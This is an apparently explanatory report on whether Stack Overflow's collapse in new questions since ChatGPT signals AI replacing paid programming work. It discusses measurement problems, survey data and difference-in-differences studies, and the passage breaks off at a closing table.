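# Activity on Knowledge Platforms as an Early Indicator of AI Substitution

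## Question sites, AI tools and the idea of an early indicator

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's technical questions, is a knowledge platform, meaning a public website whose content its users write. Wikipedia and the software host GitHub are also knowledge platforms. Stack Overflow received 109,120 new questions in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and 969 in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). Some people take this decline as an early sign that AI is replacing paid mental work.

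That reading starts from the typical question, which came from a programmer who had got stuck on a piece of work and wrote down where. If programmers now take such questions to a machine, it has taken over a small part of the activity around the job, and the change appears in a public monthly count. The trade news site PPC Land calls the count an "unusually clean instrument" in *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). It argues that visits to most websites also move with search-engine updates and paywalls, while the question count depends only on whether a programmer types a question into a public form or a chat window. The argument explains the count's appeal but is too generous, since programmers also had older reasons to stop posting.

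Official statistics are slower to show signs of AI substitution. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that the monthly US household survey is hard to narrow down to a single occupation, such as computer programmer, and that its response rate has declined over the past decade.

One would also expect an effect to appear first in software. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, give two reasons: AI has affected software engineering faster and more directly than most fields, and programmers need no licence to practise, so the profession lacks the institutional buffers of medicine or law. Jankowski goes much further in *The post-Stack Overflow developer exists*. Extrapolating from one profession, he predicts that the loss of shared learning will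 spread from programming to every knowledge profession within five to ten years, and calls software engineering "the leading indicator". Poleg is more careful in *Questions Humans Still Ask*. He lists the monthly count under AI and Work on his dashboard, with a warning that it covers one platform and not all programming work.

### How a question site works

Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened Stack Overflow to the public in September 2008. To ask a question, a user writes a title and a description, usually with the faulty code and the error message, and adds up to five tags, which label the programming language or topic. Stack Overflow describes tags as the "de-facto map" of permitted subjects. Anyone may answer, and readers vote questions and answers up or down. The highest-rated answers appear first, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted.

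The votes affect a user's score, called reputation. According to Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, a help page for the version of the site that the company sells to firms, users gain 10 points for each upvote on a question or an answer and 15 for an accepted answer, and lose 2 for each downvote they receive. Users also lose a point when they vote an answer down. Users gain privileges as they earn points, and at the highest levels they get many of the tools that moderators have.

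The people who answer questions are unpaid volunteers. In *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018), a post on his blog Joel on Software, Spolsky argues that people want to know they have made a difference, and that points matter because they show this. An upvote sorts the answers for later readers and also shows the writer that the answer helped someone. Volunteers therefore need questions to answer and an audience, and would lose both if askers went elsewhere.

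Spolsky wrote that the site's founders optimised everything not only for the person asking a question but also for the programmer who arrives from Google months later with the same problem. Much of the site's strictness follows from this. Moderators elected by users, and users with enough reputation, close questions that repeat earlier ones or fall outside the site's scope, which keeps the archive tidy but annoys newcomers. By the summer of 2026 the archive held roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers.

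Each Stack Overflow post includes its text, author, vote score and tags, and researchers can download all of it. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) uses 58 million posts in this form. Few other workplaces leave such a detailed public record of where people get stuck.

### What people contribute on other platforms

Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of question sites that share its format. These include Mathematics, for university-level problems, and MathOverflow, for research-level ones. On every site, users contribute either a question that somebody can settle or an answer that settles it.

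Like Stack Overflow, Reddit has users who post and vote, and Spolsky borrowed the idea of reputation from Reddit's "karma" score. But people also go to Reddit's communities for conversation, including jokes, complaints and opinions, and a chatbot can supply answers more easily than company. A column in Communications of the ACM contrasts Stack Overflow's focus on pure information exchange with Reddit's more social character. It reports virtually no decline in Reddit communities on the same technical topics after ChatGPT appeared.

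People write and revise shared articles on Wikipedia. An edit is not a request for help, and a reader who gets the same facts from a chatbot may never have edited anything. On GitHub, the contribution can be the work itself, since programmers store code there and propose changes to one another's projects. They also leave issues (reports of faults or requests for features), reviews of proposed changes, and comments, which *Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) treats as a visible layer of shared knowledge. An AI system that writes code can increase activity on GitHub while reducing it on Stack Overflow, so a rise or fall in activity does not mean the same thing on every site.

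### From ChatGPT to coding agents

ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, gave the public easy access to a large language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write prose and code. Some of that text came from the volunteers. Han and colleagues note that the last generation of models with openly documented training data included Stack Exchange posts, and that OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024. According to KIberblick, a programmer who asks the chatbot about an error message gets an answer in seconds, and nobody closes the question as a duplicate. But the answer stays in that person's chat history, where others with the same problem cannot find it.

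Another kind of tool works inside the editor, the program in which people write code. GitHub Copilot, the best-known early example, proposes the next lines as the programmer types. It became generally available in June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November, so November 2022 is a less clear starting point than it appears in most charts. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* describes developers who ask such assistants questions directly in the editor instead of using the forum.

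Next came coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human input. They change how programmers ask questions more than chatbots do, because a programmer may never learn of an error that the agent finds and fixes itself. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users reported working with coding agents and 63% with chatbots. The most popular agents were Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and Copilot, which by then had its own agent. Stack Overflow has since opened a trial site where agents exchange solutions with each other.

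### Replacing a source, a task or a worker

"AI is replacing Stack Overflow" and "AI is replacing programmers" describe different events, although they sound like two stages of one process. A single case is enough to show the difference.

Suppose that in 2019 a programmer at an insurance company had a program that stopped with an error message. She searched the web, found nothing that helped, and posted the message on Stack Overflow, where a volunteer in another country answered that evening. The programmer used the answer to fix the program by changing two lines of code, and her employer paid only for her time.

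Source substitution happens when a programmer takes a question to an AI tool instead of to a website or another person. This leaves one fewer question for volunteers to answer and one fewer page for the public to read. The programmer's own work changes little, since she still has to judge the answer, change the code and test it. In INET Oxford's *ChatGPT led to a 25% drop in activity on Stack Overflow*, Maria del Rio-Chanona described her team's hypothesis that people "are asking privately on ChatGPT instead". The 2026 survey is consistent with this. In it, 70% of respondents named an AI agent as a place they look for answers, and 64% said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions. But 83% still searched online, so many were using AI alongside older sources rather than in place of all of them.

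Task substitution happens when an AI tool does work that a person used to do. For example, a coding agent now reads the error message, finds the cause, fixes the code and runs the tests, and the programmer reviews the result. Programmers used to do most of this work themselves, without help from volunteers on question sites, so a count of public questions can miss the substitution. In the same survey, the most common uses of AI in development were generating code in familiar areas (67%) and debugging (61%). Debugging used to lead to questions on Stack Overflow, but writing familiar code presumably led to few, because people seldom ask strangers about what they already know.

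Worker substitution happens when an employer or client needs fewer people, or fewer paid hours, because AI does the work. The insurance company might not replace a colleague who retires, or might buy less time from a contractor. Task substitution does not always lead to this, because the programmer may use the hour she saved for repairs that nobody had got round to. In this example, the AI tool most completely displaced the unpaid volunteer.

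AI can also be a complement, the opposite of a substitute, and lead people to do, use or need more of something. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* raises the possibility that volunteers on question sites could use a language model to help with a wider range of questions. The 2026 survey shows a small complementary effect, with 16% saying they visited Stack Overflow more in order to check the sources behind AI answers. Cheaper repairs might also lead an employer to start a project it could not afford before, and that project might need another programmer. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which follows US payroll records by occupation, makes a related distinction between automation, in which users hand over a task entirely, and augmentation, in which they work on it with the AI system.

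### What would make platform activity a leading indicator

A leading indicator changes before the outcome it helps to predict. For example, permits for new houses tend to fall before builders lay off workers. Economists combine several such measures into an index. OECD's *Composite leading indicator (CLI)* describes one designed to give early signals of turning points in the business cycle, which shows movements "in qualitative rather than quantitative terms". Even a well-tested indicator like this can signal that the economy is about to turn without showing how far it will go.

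The Stanford dashboard applies the term to AI and jobs. It suggests that certain groups of workers, such as the youngest people in the occupations most exposed to AI, may show early what later happens to others. Platform activity would have to change even earlier, before payrolls change at all. The argument that it does is that people first adopt AI tools, then contribute less in public, and employers later need less paid work.

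If AI causes both questions and jobs to decline, adoption reduces both but affects questions sooner. The fall in questions does not itself cause job losses. Building permits are a safer indicator of house-building, because a builder generally needs a permit before starting work. No comparable requirement links a Stack Overflow post to a salary. Someone who knows only the question count must infer that AI caused the fall, then predict a loss of work that has not happened yet.

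Adoption is the best-documented part. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The respondents chose to take the survey, and "using" covers anything from an occasional query to a full day with an agent, but adoption has almost certainly risen.

People may adopt AI and still contribute as much as before, or more. Contributions may also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and Stack Overflow's monthly count had already peaked in 2014. Even where AI causes the decline, it is not obvious what has been lost. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that the decline is equally consistent with a shrinking of shared knowledge and with a move of the same reasoning into private chats and internal wikis, where outsiders cannot count it.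 Stack Overflow's head of community makes a similar argument in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), saying that predictions of the company's demise confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. The company has an interest in saying so, but the statement fairly describes source substitution.

The evidence that fewer contributions mean less paid work is weaker. Jiang followed about 38,000 freelance developers on GitHub from 2019 to 2025 and compared each person's output, such as code changes and completed proposals, with their public exchanges, such as reviews and comments on other people's projects. The two used to rise and fall together. After mid-2022 the association weakened by about 44%, and in a subsample of 237 developers the timing matched the quarter in which each said they had adopted AI. A developer who goes quiet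 in public may therefore be producing as much as ever, so a drop in public activity is a less reliable sign of less work than it once was.

Paid work can also decline for reasons unrelated to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports research in which job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and tracked rising interest rates more closely. Advertisements for programmers and questions from programmers could therefore fall together for largely separate reasons, and a chart of the two would be hard to distinguish from one in which the fall in questions had correctly signaled that AI would replace paid work.

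## What a count of new questions measures

Before a question appears on Stack Overflow, a programmer has to meet a problem, fail to solve it by other means and decide to post it. The monthly question count is therefore a product of four quantities:

questions = programmers × problems each one meets × share left unsolved × share of those posted publicly

A problem counts as unsolved here if the programmer has not found an answer in the site's archive or gotten one from colleagues or an AI tool. Only the number of programmers relates directly to employment.

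Suppose, for illustration, that 20 million programmers each meet 10 problems a month. If 1% of those 200 million problems stay unsolved, and programmers post 5% of these 2 million, the site receives 100,000 questions, close to the real figure for November 2022. If AI then solves 95% of the 2 million, and programmers post only 2.5% of the rest, the site receives 2,500 questions, a fall of 97.5%, even though all 20 million programmers still have their jobs.

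Job losses, by contrast, would be hard to detect in the count. If a tenth of the programmers lost their jobs and nothing else changed, the count would fall from 100,000 to 90,000. Ordinary variation is larger than that. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, the actual count was about 18% above that year's monthly average.

The real count of new questions fell by a factor of about 113 between November 2022 and September 2026. AI might have solved 95% of the leftover problems while programmers cut the share of unsolved problems they posted to less than a fifth of its old level, or it might have solved 99% while posting habits barely changed. Both scenarios produce the same count, but the first leaves programmers with five times as many unsolved problems.

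AI can also increase some of these quantities. In an early post about its traffic, Stack Overflow expected fewer questions from first-time coders, but also more developers and a surge of new problems created by AI tools. If the company was right about both increases, the share of problems left unsolved and the share posted must together have fallen by more than a factor of 113.

When a chatbot repeats an answer that Stack Overflow already holds, the site usually loses a visit rather than a question, because the programmer would have read the old page and posted nothing. AI lowers the count of new questions only when it solves a problem that the archive did not cover or that the programmer could not find there. A growing archive also lowers the count, even without AI. Stack Overflow (2018) called its existing questions a big reason for not having more new ones, when its yearly figures had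 slipped slightly.

### Asking the public or asking a chatbot

The share of their problems that people post as public questions depends on the time and effort that posting takes and on what they expect to get from it. A volunteer may take hours to answer or never answer at all, and the asker must write the problem up so that a stranger can follow it.

People who post a question on the site also risk a bad reception, whereas a chatbot does not close questions. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, an essay by a programmer who used to answer questions there, describes newcomers whose questions moderators closed within minutes as duplicates, with a link to an eight-year-old thread that might not match their problem.

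A public question stays online under a username, so the asker has to remove her employer's confidential code and may not want colleagues to see what she doesn't know. Asking a chatbot avoids that embarrassment, but any code she includes still goes to an outside company unless her employer has arranged otherwise.

People's advantage over AI is that their answers are trusted more. In its 2026 Developer Survey, Stack Overflow asked how far respondents trust AI output at work. The most common answer, from 48%, was that they trust it when they can easily verify it. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. But a programmer can often verify a fix for an error message in a minute by running the code, so limited trust is enough for much of what people used to ask on Stack Overflow.

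A programmer can gain more by asking a chatbot than by posting a public question, even if the chatbot is right less often than the volunteers who answer. Suppose a working answer is worth 60 minutes of the programmer's time. A public question takes 20 minutes to write and brings a usable answer 70% of the time, for an expected gain of 22 minutes, ignoring the wait. A chatbot takes 7 minutes to ask and check and is right half the time, for an expected gain of 23 minutes. These numbers are invented, but in any version of them the chatbot's advantage comes mostly from how little time it takes to use.

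In this example the programmer would still post the problem after the chatbot failed, because a public question is still worth 22 minutes to her. The count of new questions would then fall by half, far less than it actually did. So either chatbots now fail on very few of these problems, or people go somewhere other than Stack Overflow when they do.

Some evidence suggests that they go elsewhere. When Stack Overflow asked in 2026 where people look for specific answers, 72% named the people they work with, 63% the code itself and 60% documentation. In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), the freelance developer Vincent Schmalbach says he goes to the issue pages on GitHub, where a library's own developers discuss its faults. Behnam Bastani, who runs an AI company, told ITPro that engineers at his firm visit Stack Overflow only for obscure low-level debugging,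 and called a web forum "a last resort". Two people are too few to generalize from, but both describe a change in the share posted as well as in the share solved.

### Passing a problem on

The economist Luis Garicano presented a general model of who asks whom for help in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers face problems that range from common to rare, and learning to solve each kind takes effort. It is efficient for ordinary workers to learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who learn to solve the rare ones and use that knowledge to help many workers. This forms a pyramid, with many workers at the bottom and a few specialists above them.

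The number of workers one specialist can support depends on how many problems those workers pass on. Suppose each worker meets 10 problems a month and passes one to a specialist, who spends an hour and a half on it. A specialist with 150 hours a month can then support 100 workers. If a new tool lets workers solve half of the problems they used to pass on, the same specialist can support 200. For the same workload, the firm then needs half as many specialists but the same number of ordinary workers.

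Stack Overflow works like an extra layer of unpaid specialists outside the firm. In Garicano's terms, a falling question count means programmers pass fewer problems to this layer, so fewer volunteers have questions to answer. Whether employers also need fewer paid specialists depends on how many problems programmers still take to senior colleagues, and those conversations leave no public record.

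The model also distinguishes easier learning from easier communication. When knowledge becomes easier to acquire, workers learn more and pass on fewer problems. When communication becomes easier, they learn less and pass on more problems, because they can get help quickly. A chatbot plausibly makes both easier. It can teach a programmer how something works, or it can supply a fix that she pastes in without learning anything and asks for again next month. In the second case she asks more questions than before, but all of them in private. The public count would fall in both cases, so we cannot tell from it whether programmers have become more self-sufficient or more dependent.

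### The monthly series

The best public source for the count is the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, which lets anyone query the network's database. According to PPC Land, the query behind most recent reports counts all posts marked as questions and groups them by the month they were created. PPC Land read the results in early August 2026, and KIberblick did so in late October.

| Month | PPC Land, August reading | KIberblick, October reading |
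|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | – | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | – | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | – | 969 |
| October 2026 (to the 24th) | – | 808 |

The decline began before ChatGPT but has since become much steeper. The annual total fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. The count has recently levelled off, at about 33 questions a day in August 2026, 32 in September and 34 in the first 24 days of October. This may only mean that the count has little room left to fall.

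*I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* reports an independent count that gives nearly the same numbers. It covers every month from August 2008 to July 2026 and uses the network's API, which lets a program request the site's data. The API returned 207,189 questions for March 2014 and 1,346 for July 2026, fewer than the 3,744 the site received in August 2008, when it was still in closed testing.

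### Why published figures disagree

The main table in the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, so the count for a given month changes after the month has ended. The count for July 2026 was 1,442 in early August. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu gave it as 1,304 on 15 August, and by late October it was 1,175, a drop of nearly a fifth in under three months. Over the same period, the count for March 2014 fell by only 35 out of 207,000, presumably because moderators and askers had deleted what they wanted to delete long ago.

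The count for a recent month is therefore higher than it will be later. PPC Land correctly concludes that the true long-run fall from the peak is probably steeper than the published 99.3%, because older months have had more time to lose questions.

Deletion cannot explain why the counts for other months rose. Between the August and October readings, the count for December 2025 rose from 3,314 to 4,166 (a third published figure is 3,862), and the count for June 2026 rose from 1,076 to 1,705. Users can restore deleted questions, but it seems unlikely that they restored hundreds from a single month.

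These revisions can reverse a short-term trend. In August, the data showed a 34% rise from June to July, and PPC Land wondered whether the decline might be stabilising. In October, the data showed a 31% fall between the same two months.

The missing questions may be in a newer post format. In October 2025 Stack Overflow began testing open-ended question types, such as requests for best practices or recommended tools, with a tenth of its users. These questions have no accepted answer and earn no reputation. In the discussion thread *opinion based questions are missing from sede* (the Data Explorer), a user reported that the new posts did not appear in the public data. Staff explained that the database gives them the same type as ordinary questions, so any count should include them unless someone deliberately excludes them.

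If that account is right, the standard query should catch the new format. But the timing of the changes suggests that some posts may have been missing from the first reading. The count for December 2024, well before the test, hardly changed between the two readings, while the counts for December 2025 and June 2026 both rose, as they would if the database had added missing posts in the meantime. The July 2026 count should then have risen too, unless deletions outweighed the additions. The cause remains unclear, and with a monthly total near 1,000, even a few hundred missing posts would matter.

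Some errors come from careless reading. In early January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) put the monthly count at about 300 questions. PPC Land's figure for the full month is 2,910, or about 94 a day, so Slashdot probably mistook the first three days' count for a full month's. ITPro reports a peak of more than 250,000 questions a month without naming a source. That figure is well above every count taken from the Data Explorer, though it may include deleted questions.

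Anyone using the count as an indicator can avoid most of these problems. The Data Explorer has a second table that keeps deleted posts, and the blog post *Stack Overflow’s forum is dead thanks to AI* (jpluimers, 2026) includes queries that use it. That table is better for measuring how often people seek help, because it includes questions that people asked and moderators later deleted, but it will also contain more spam. An analyst who prefers the main table should at least count each month's questions the same number of days after the month ends, say 60.

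An error of 600 questions is too small to change the broad result, a fall of more than 100,000, but it can invalidate a comparison between two months in 2026.

### Askers, answerers and readers

The question count covers only a small part of what people do on the site. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 82% of respondents visited at least a few times a month. But 31% had never asked, answered, voted or commented, and another 38% did so less than once a year. Only about 10% took part at least a few times a month. The survey attracts people who already know the site, so the share of silent readers among all programmers is probably higher.

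Respondents ranked what interested them most on a visit. Reading and voting on comments came first, opening a page from a search second, asking a question third and answering a question sixth. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, mentions roughly 100 million users. If that figure is right, there was one new question in September 2026 for every 100,000 users.

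Readers and askers can leave at different speeds. Most visitors arrive from search engines and read old answers, which remain available when new questions stop. In *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, The Pragmatic Engineer therefore expected visits to fall more slowly than questions at first. It also described how fewer questions might later reduce visits, because the site gets fewer up-to-date answers, its pages become dated, and search engines send fewer people to them.

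The number of answers per question also changes over time. In the charts by jpluimers, which include deleted posts, the site received more than one answer per question until roughly 2018 and fewer than one from 2020, so the decline began before ChatGPT existed. A drop in answers can cause a later drop in questions, because a programmer who expects no reply has little reason to post.

The number of visits would measure source substitution better than the question count, since most people used the site to read rather than post. Researchers use the question count largely because the public query tools cover posts, while Stack Overflow holds the full traffic data.

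### Reported AI use beside the count

A crude test compares the count of new questions with the rise in reported AI use, from 44% of surveyed developers in 2023 to 79% in 2025. If every AI user stopped posting and everyone else carried on as in 2022, the count, as a share of its 2022 level, should equal the share of developers who do not use AI.

| Year | New questions (PPC Land) | As a share of 2022 | Developers not using AI tools (Stack Overflow) |
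|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 100% | – |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 59% | 56% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 30% | 38% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 8% | 21% |

In 2023 the count fell almost as far as it would have if every AI user had stopped posting, although many must still have posted occasionally. In 2024 and 2025 it fell further than even that extreme assumption implies. The spread of AI tools therefore cannot explain the whole fall unless AI users used to ask far more than their share of questions, which is possible. Otherwise, people who report no AI use must also have posted less.

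Some of those people may have been using AI without counting it. Schmalbach told ITPro that when he searches Google he usually just reads the AI-written overview at the top. A developer who does only that might answer "no" when asked about using AI tools at work. Non-users could also leave for reasons unrelated to AI.

The adoption figures also have faults. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that in 2025 Stack Overflow replaced a yes-or-no question in its survey with one about frequency. The number of respondents has also fallen, from about 90,000 in 2023 to more than 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. If people who rely on AI stop visiting the site, they may also stop seeing its survey, and the results would understate how many developers use AI.

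Stack Overflow's summaries for 2026 give no figure comparable to the earlier ones and focus on how heavily people use the tools. The company reports that 73% of respondents who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. According to its survey overview, 80% of respondents use AI for at least an hour a day, but in the accompanying blog post the same breakdown seems to cover only daily users.

How heavily developers use AI may explain more of the recent fall in questions than how many of them use it. Stack Overflow reported that 31% of respondents used AI agents in 2025 and 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. Over roughly the same period, from September 2025 to September 2026, the question count fell by 84%, from about 6,000 to 969. The adoption series would count a developer as one user in both years even if they went from occasional chatbot queries to working with a coding agent all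 day. The correlation between agent use and the fall in questions does not prove that one caused the other, and stronger evidence needs a comparison with sites that AI affected less.

### Stack Overflow's reply

On 28 October 2026, a headline about "fewer than 1000 questions a month" drew about 700 comments on Hacker News, a programmers' forum. The company replied the next day in a statement quoted by Slashdot. The company accepted that AI has changed how developers behave and cited its survey, in which 64% said they visit less often for simple questions. It added that developers also report asking more advanced questions and coming to the site to verify AI answers.

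Most of the statement concerns the business. Stack Overflow says its content helps train and improve AI models, so an answer that a developer gets inside an editor may have begun as a volunteer's post. ITPro names Google Cloud, OpenAI and Microsoft among Stack Overflow's data partners. The company also sells Stack Internal, a private version for firms, and runs Stack Overflow for Agents, its trial site for AI agents. The PHP Architect episode *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato* discusses why the agents use questions and answers less than they use reusable plans and short notes on what they have learned.

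The reply fairly answers people who take the chart as proof that the company is finished, because a firm can earn money from an archive that hardly grows and from customers whose questions the public never sees. ITPro reports that more than 25,000 organisations use Stack Internal. The public count excludes the questions their employees post there, even though a person still asks them and a person may still answer.

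The statement is much weaker on the count of new questions, for which Slashdot's long quotation gives no figures. The 64% of people who visit less can't be used to estimate the count, because we don't know how much less they visit and most visitors rarely post. The 16% who visit more to check AI answers, a smaller share than the year before according to Stack Overflow, can't be used either, because looking up a source doesn't add a question.

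The remark about advanced questions needs care because, if simple questions disappear, advanced ones make up a larger share of the remainder even when their number also falls. The site received 969 questions of all kinds in September 2026, compared with 109,120 in November 2022. The monthly number of advanced questions could have risen between those months only if fewer than 969 of the November 2022 questions, or less than 1%, were advanced. It is much more likely that advanced questions have also become rarer on the public site, and that developers now take most of them to an AI tool, a colleague or a project's own pages.

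## Comparing affected sites with less affected ones

The number of questions on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT appeared, so Stack Overflow's data alone cannot show how far the number would have fallen anyway. Researchers have tried to work this out, usually with difference-in-differences, a method that estimates AI's effect by comparing the change at affected sites with the change at less affected ones over the same months.

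### Difference-in-differences by example

Suppose site A takes programming questions, which a new chatbot answers well, and site B takes questions the chatbot is little help with. The table gives invented weekly question counts for both sites.

| Site | Before the chatbot | After the chatbot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| B | 200 | 180 | −10% |

Site B is the control platform, a site thought to be little affected by AI. Researchers use it to estimate what would have happened to site A without the chatbot. If site A had shrunk at the same rate as site B, it would have received 900 questions a week. It received 700, which is 22% fewer. Researchers attribute this gap to the chatbot, and the rest of site A's decline to whatever also reduced questions on site B.

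Subtracting site B's loss of 20 questions from site A's loss of 300 would be meaningless, because site B started with only 200. Researchers therefore use logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal differences. In natural logs, site A changed by −0.36 and site B by −0.11. The difference is −0.25, which converts back into a 22% fall at site A relative to site B.

The two sites can differ in size and subject, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI both sites would have changed in the same way. Researchers can't test this assumption for the months after the chatbot's release, because they can't observe site A without the chatbot. They can only check whether the sites followed similar trends before the release. Even if the trends were similar, something else could have affected site A alone in the month the chatbot came out.

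### Stack Overflow and four other sites

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) made the fullest comparison of this kind for Stack Overflow in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, the published version of their 2023 preprint. They used Mathematics and MathOverflow as controls because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics and scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams. They also used the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese question site for programmers, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China.

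They counted posts, meaning questions and answers together, on each site in each week from January 2022 to the end of May 2023. That gave them 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 after it. They then fitted this equation:

log(posts) = platform effect + week effect + β × treated + error

The platform effect is a constant for each site and accounts for Stack Overflow being far larger than the others. The week effect is the same for all five sites and accounts for anything that raises or lowers activity everywhere, such as a holiday. "Treated" equals one for Stack Overflow from the week of ChatGPT's release onward and zero otherwise. The coefficient β therefore measures how far Stack Overflow fell relative to the other four. The same equation would give a β of −0.25 for sites A and B in the table above.

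For Stack Overflow, β was −0.163, an average fall of 15% over the six months. The fall grew over that period as more people took up ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each week. They found a steady decline that began about eight weeks after the release and levelled off at around 25% by late April 2023. Traffic to ChatGPT peaked at about the same time.

These estimates are fairly imprecise. The standard error of β is 0.058, so the range within two standard errors of the estimate is a fall of about 5% to 24%. For questions alone, β was −0.105, a fall of 10%, and the same range runs from a fall of 20% to a rise of about 1%. That result is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The evidence is therefore weakest for the question count, which people now cite as an early indicator. The larger fall in posts implies that answers fell more than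 questions.

Several checks support the assumption of parallel trends. Stack Overflow and the other sites followed similar trends before the release. The result also held when the researchers gave each site its own time trend, started the data in January 2019, or dropped the Russian and Chinese sites.

They also looked for the effect in individual people, using the 89,184 responses to Stack Overflow's 2023 survey. They compared ChatGPT users with non-users of the same age, education, experience, industry and programming language. Among people who had posted at least once, ChatGPT users were less likely to contribute weekly, but only by about 0.8 percentage points, which is much smaller than the fall in posts. The researchers point out that people who had left Stack Overflow because of ChatGPT were less likely to see its survey, which would shrink the gap. The survey also covers a single moment,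 so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people post less or whether people who posted less were more likely to use ChatGPT.

### What could distort the estimate

The study has only one affected site. Its standard errors allow for shocks common to all the platforms in a given month, but they cannot measure how often Stack Overflow would drift away from four other sites for site-specific reasons. β therefore includes the effect of anything that happened only to Stack Overflow in late 2022 or early 2023.

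One such event was Stack Overflow's ban on answers written with ChatGPT, which began on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. According to Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, moderators objected that these answers were often wrong despite being well written, and that volunteers could not keep up with checking them. If the ban discouraged some people from answering, the estimate counts their lost posts as an effect of ChatGPT. In a sense they are, but they were not lost through source substitution.

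The control platforms have their own weaknesses. Programmers in Russia and China could reach ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could not tell how many did. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also began during the study period, and its start is visible in the data. Dropping the Russian and Chinese sites avoids both problems but leaves two sites about mathematics as the only guide to what programmers would have done without ChatGPT.

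AI also reached the control platforms to some extent. Suppose the chatbot caused half of site B's fall in the example. Without it, site B would have fallen by only 5%, and site A would have received 950 questions. The chatbot's true effect on site A would be a 26% fall, but the method gives 22% by counting all of site B's decline as normal. The estimate is too small whenever AI reduces activity on the control platforms, so Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25% a lower bound.

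The estimate is a lower bound only if the other assumptions hold. If Stack Overflow also lost posts for a reason that did not affect the other four sites, the estimate could be too large, and the two errors could partly cancel out.

AI's spread to the control platforms is also why the researchers did not extend the comparison past May 2023. Models at least as good as the first ChatGPT, including some that anyone could download, became available in Russia and China, and newer models became much better at mathematics. The four sites could no longer show what would have happened without AI. For the following year, the researchers report only raw figures, which show weekly posts on Stack Overflow falling from 60,000 in May 2022 to 30,000 in May 2024.

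### The same topics a year earlier

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Burtch, Lee and Chen compared the 50 most popular topics on Stack Overflow with the same topics a year earlier, so they didn't need other question sites as a control. They compared the change from autumn to winter in 2022–23, the period in which ChatGPT appeared, with the change over the same months in 2021–22. This removes seasonal swings such as the lull at Christmas.

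They found that questions per topic fell after the release. Burtch's slides on the study give an average fall of about 15%, or 150 fewer questions per topic each week. The fall grew over time here too, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite the study as finding a drop of roughly 20% within 15 weeks.

Burtch and colleagues used a different method, synthetic control, to study visits to Stack Overflow. They took daily traffic estimates for the 1,000 most popular websites and used an algorithm to find the weighted mix of other sites that best matched Stack Overflow's traffic before ChatGPT. They used that mix to forecast the traffic Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT. Actual traffic fell short of the forecast by about a million people a day, or 12% of the earlier level. In the slides, the loss by the end of March 2023 is about 15%.

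The traffic result is useful because it also covers people who only read. But the data began in September 2022, so the algorithm had only about three months of data on Stack Overflow's normal traffic. Some of the other 1,000 websites may also have lost visitors to ChatGPT, which would again make the estimated loss too small.

A third team, Xue, Wang and colleagues, reached similar figures. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (2026) estimated that questions fell by 14.09% on average, with the fall reaching 27.88% by May 2023. An earlier version, *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer* (2023), put the average fall at only 2.6%. Both versions study the same site and the same event, so the more than fivefold difference between their estimates comes from a change of design or data.

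| Study | What fell | Comparison | Average fall | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Posts | Four other sites | 15% | About 25%, late April 2023 |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Questions | Four other sites | 10% | – |
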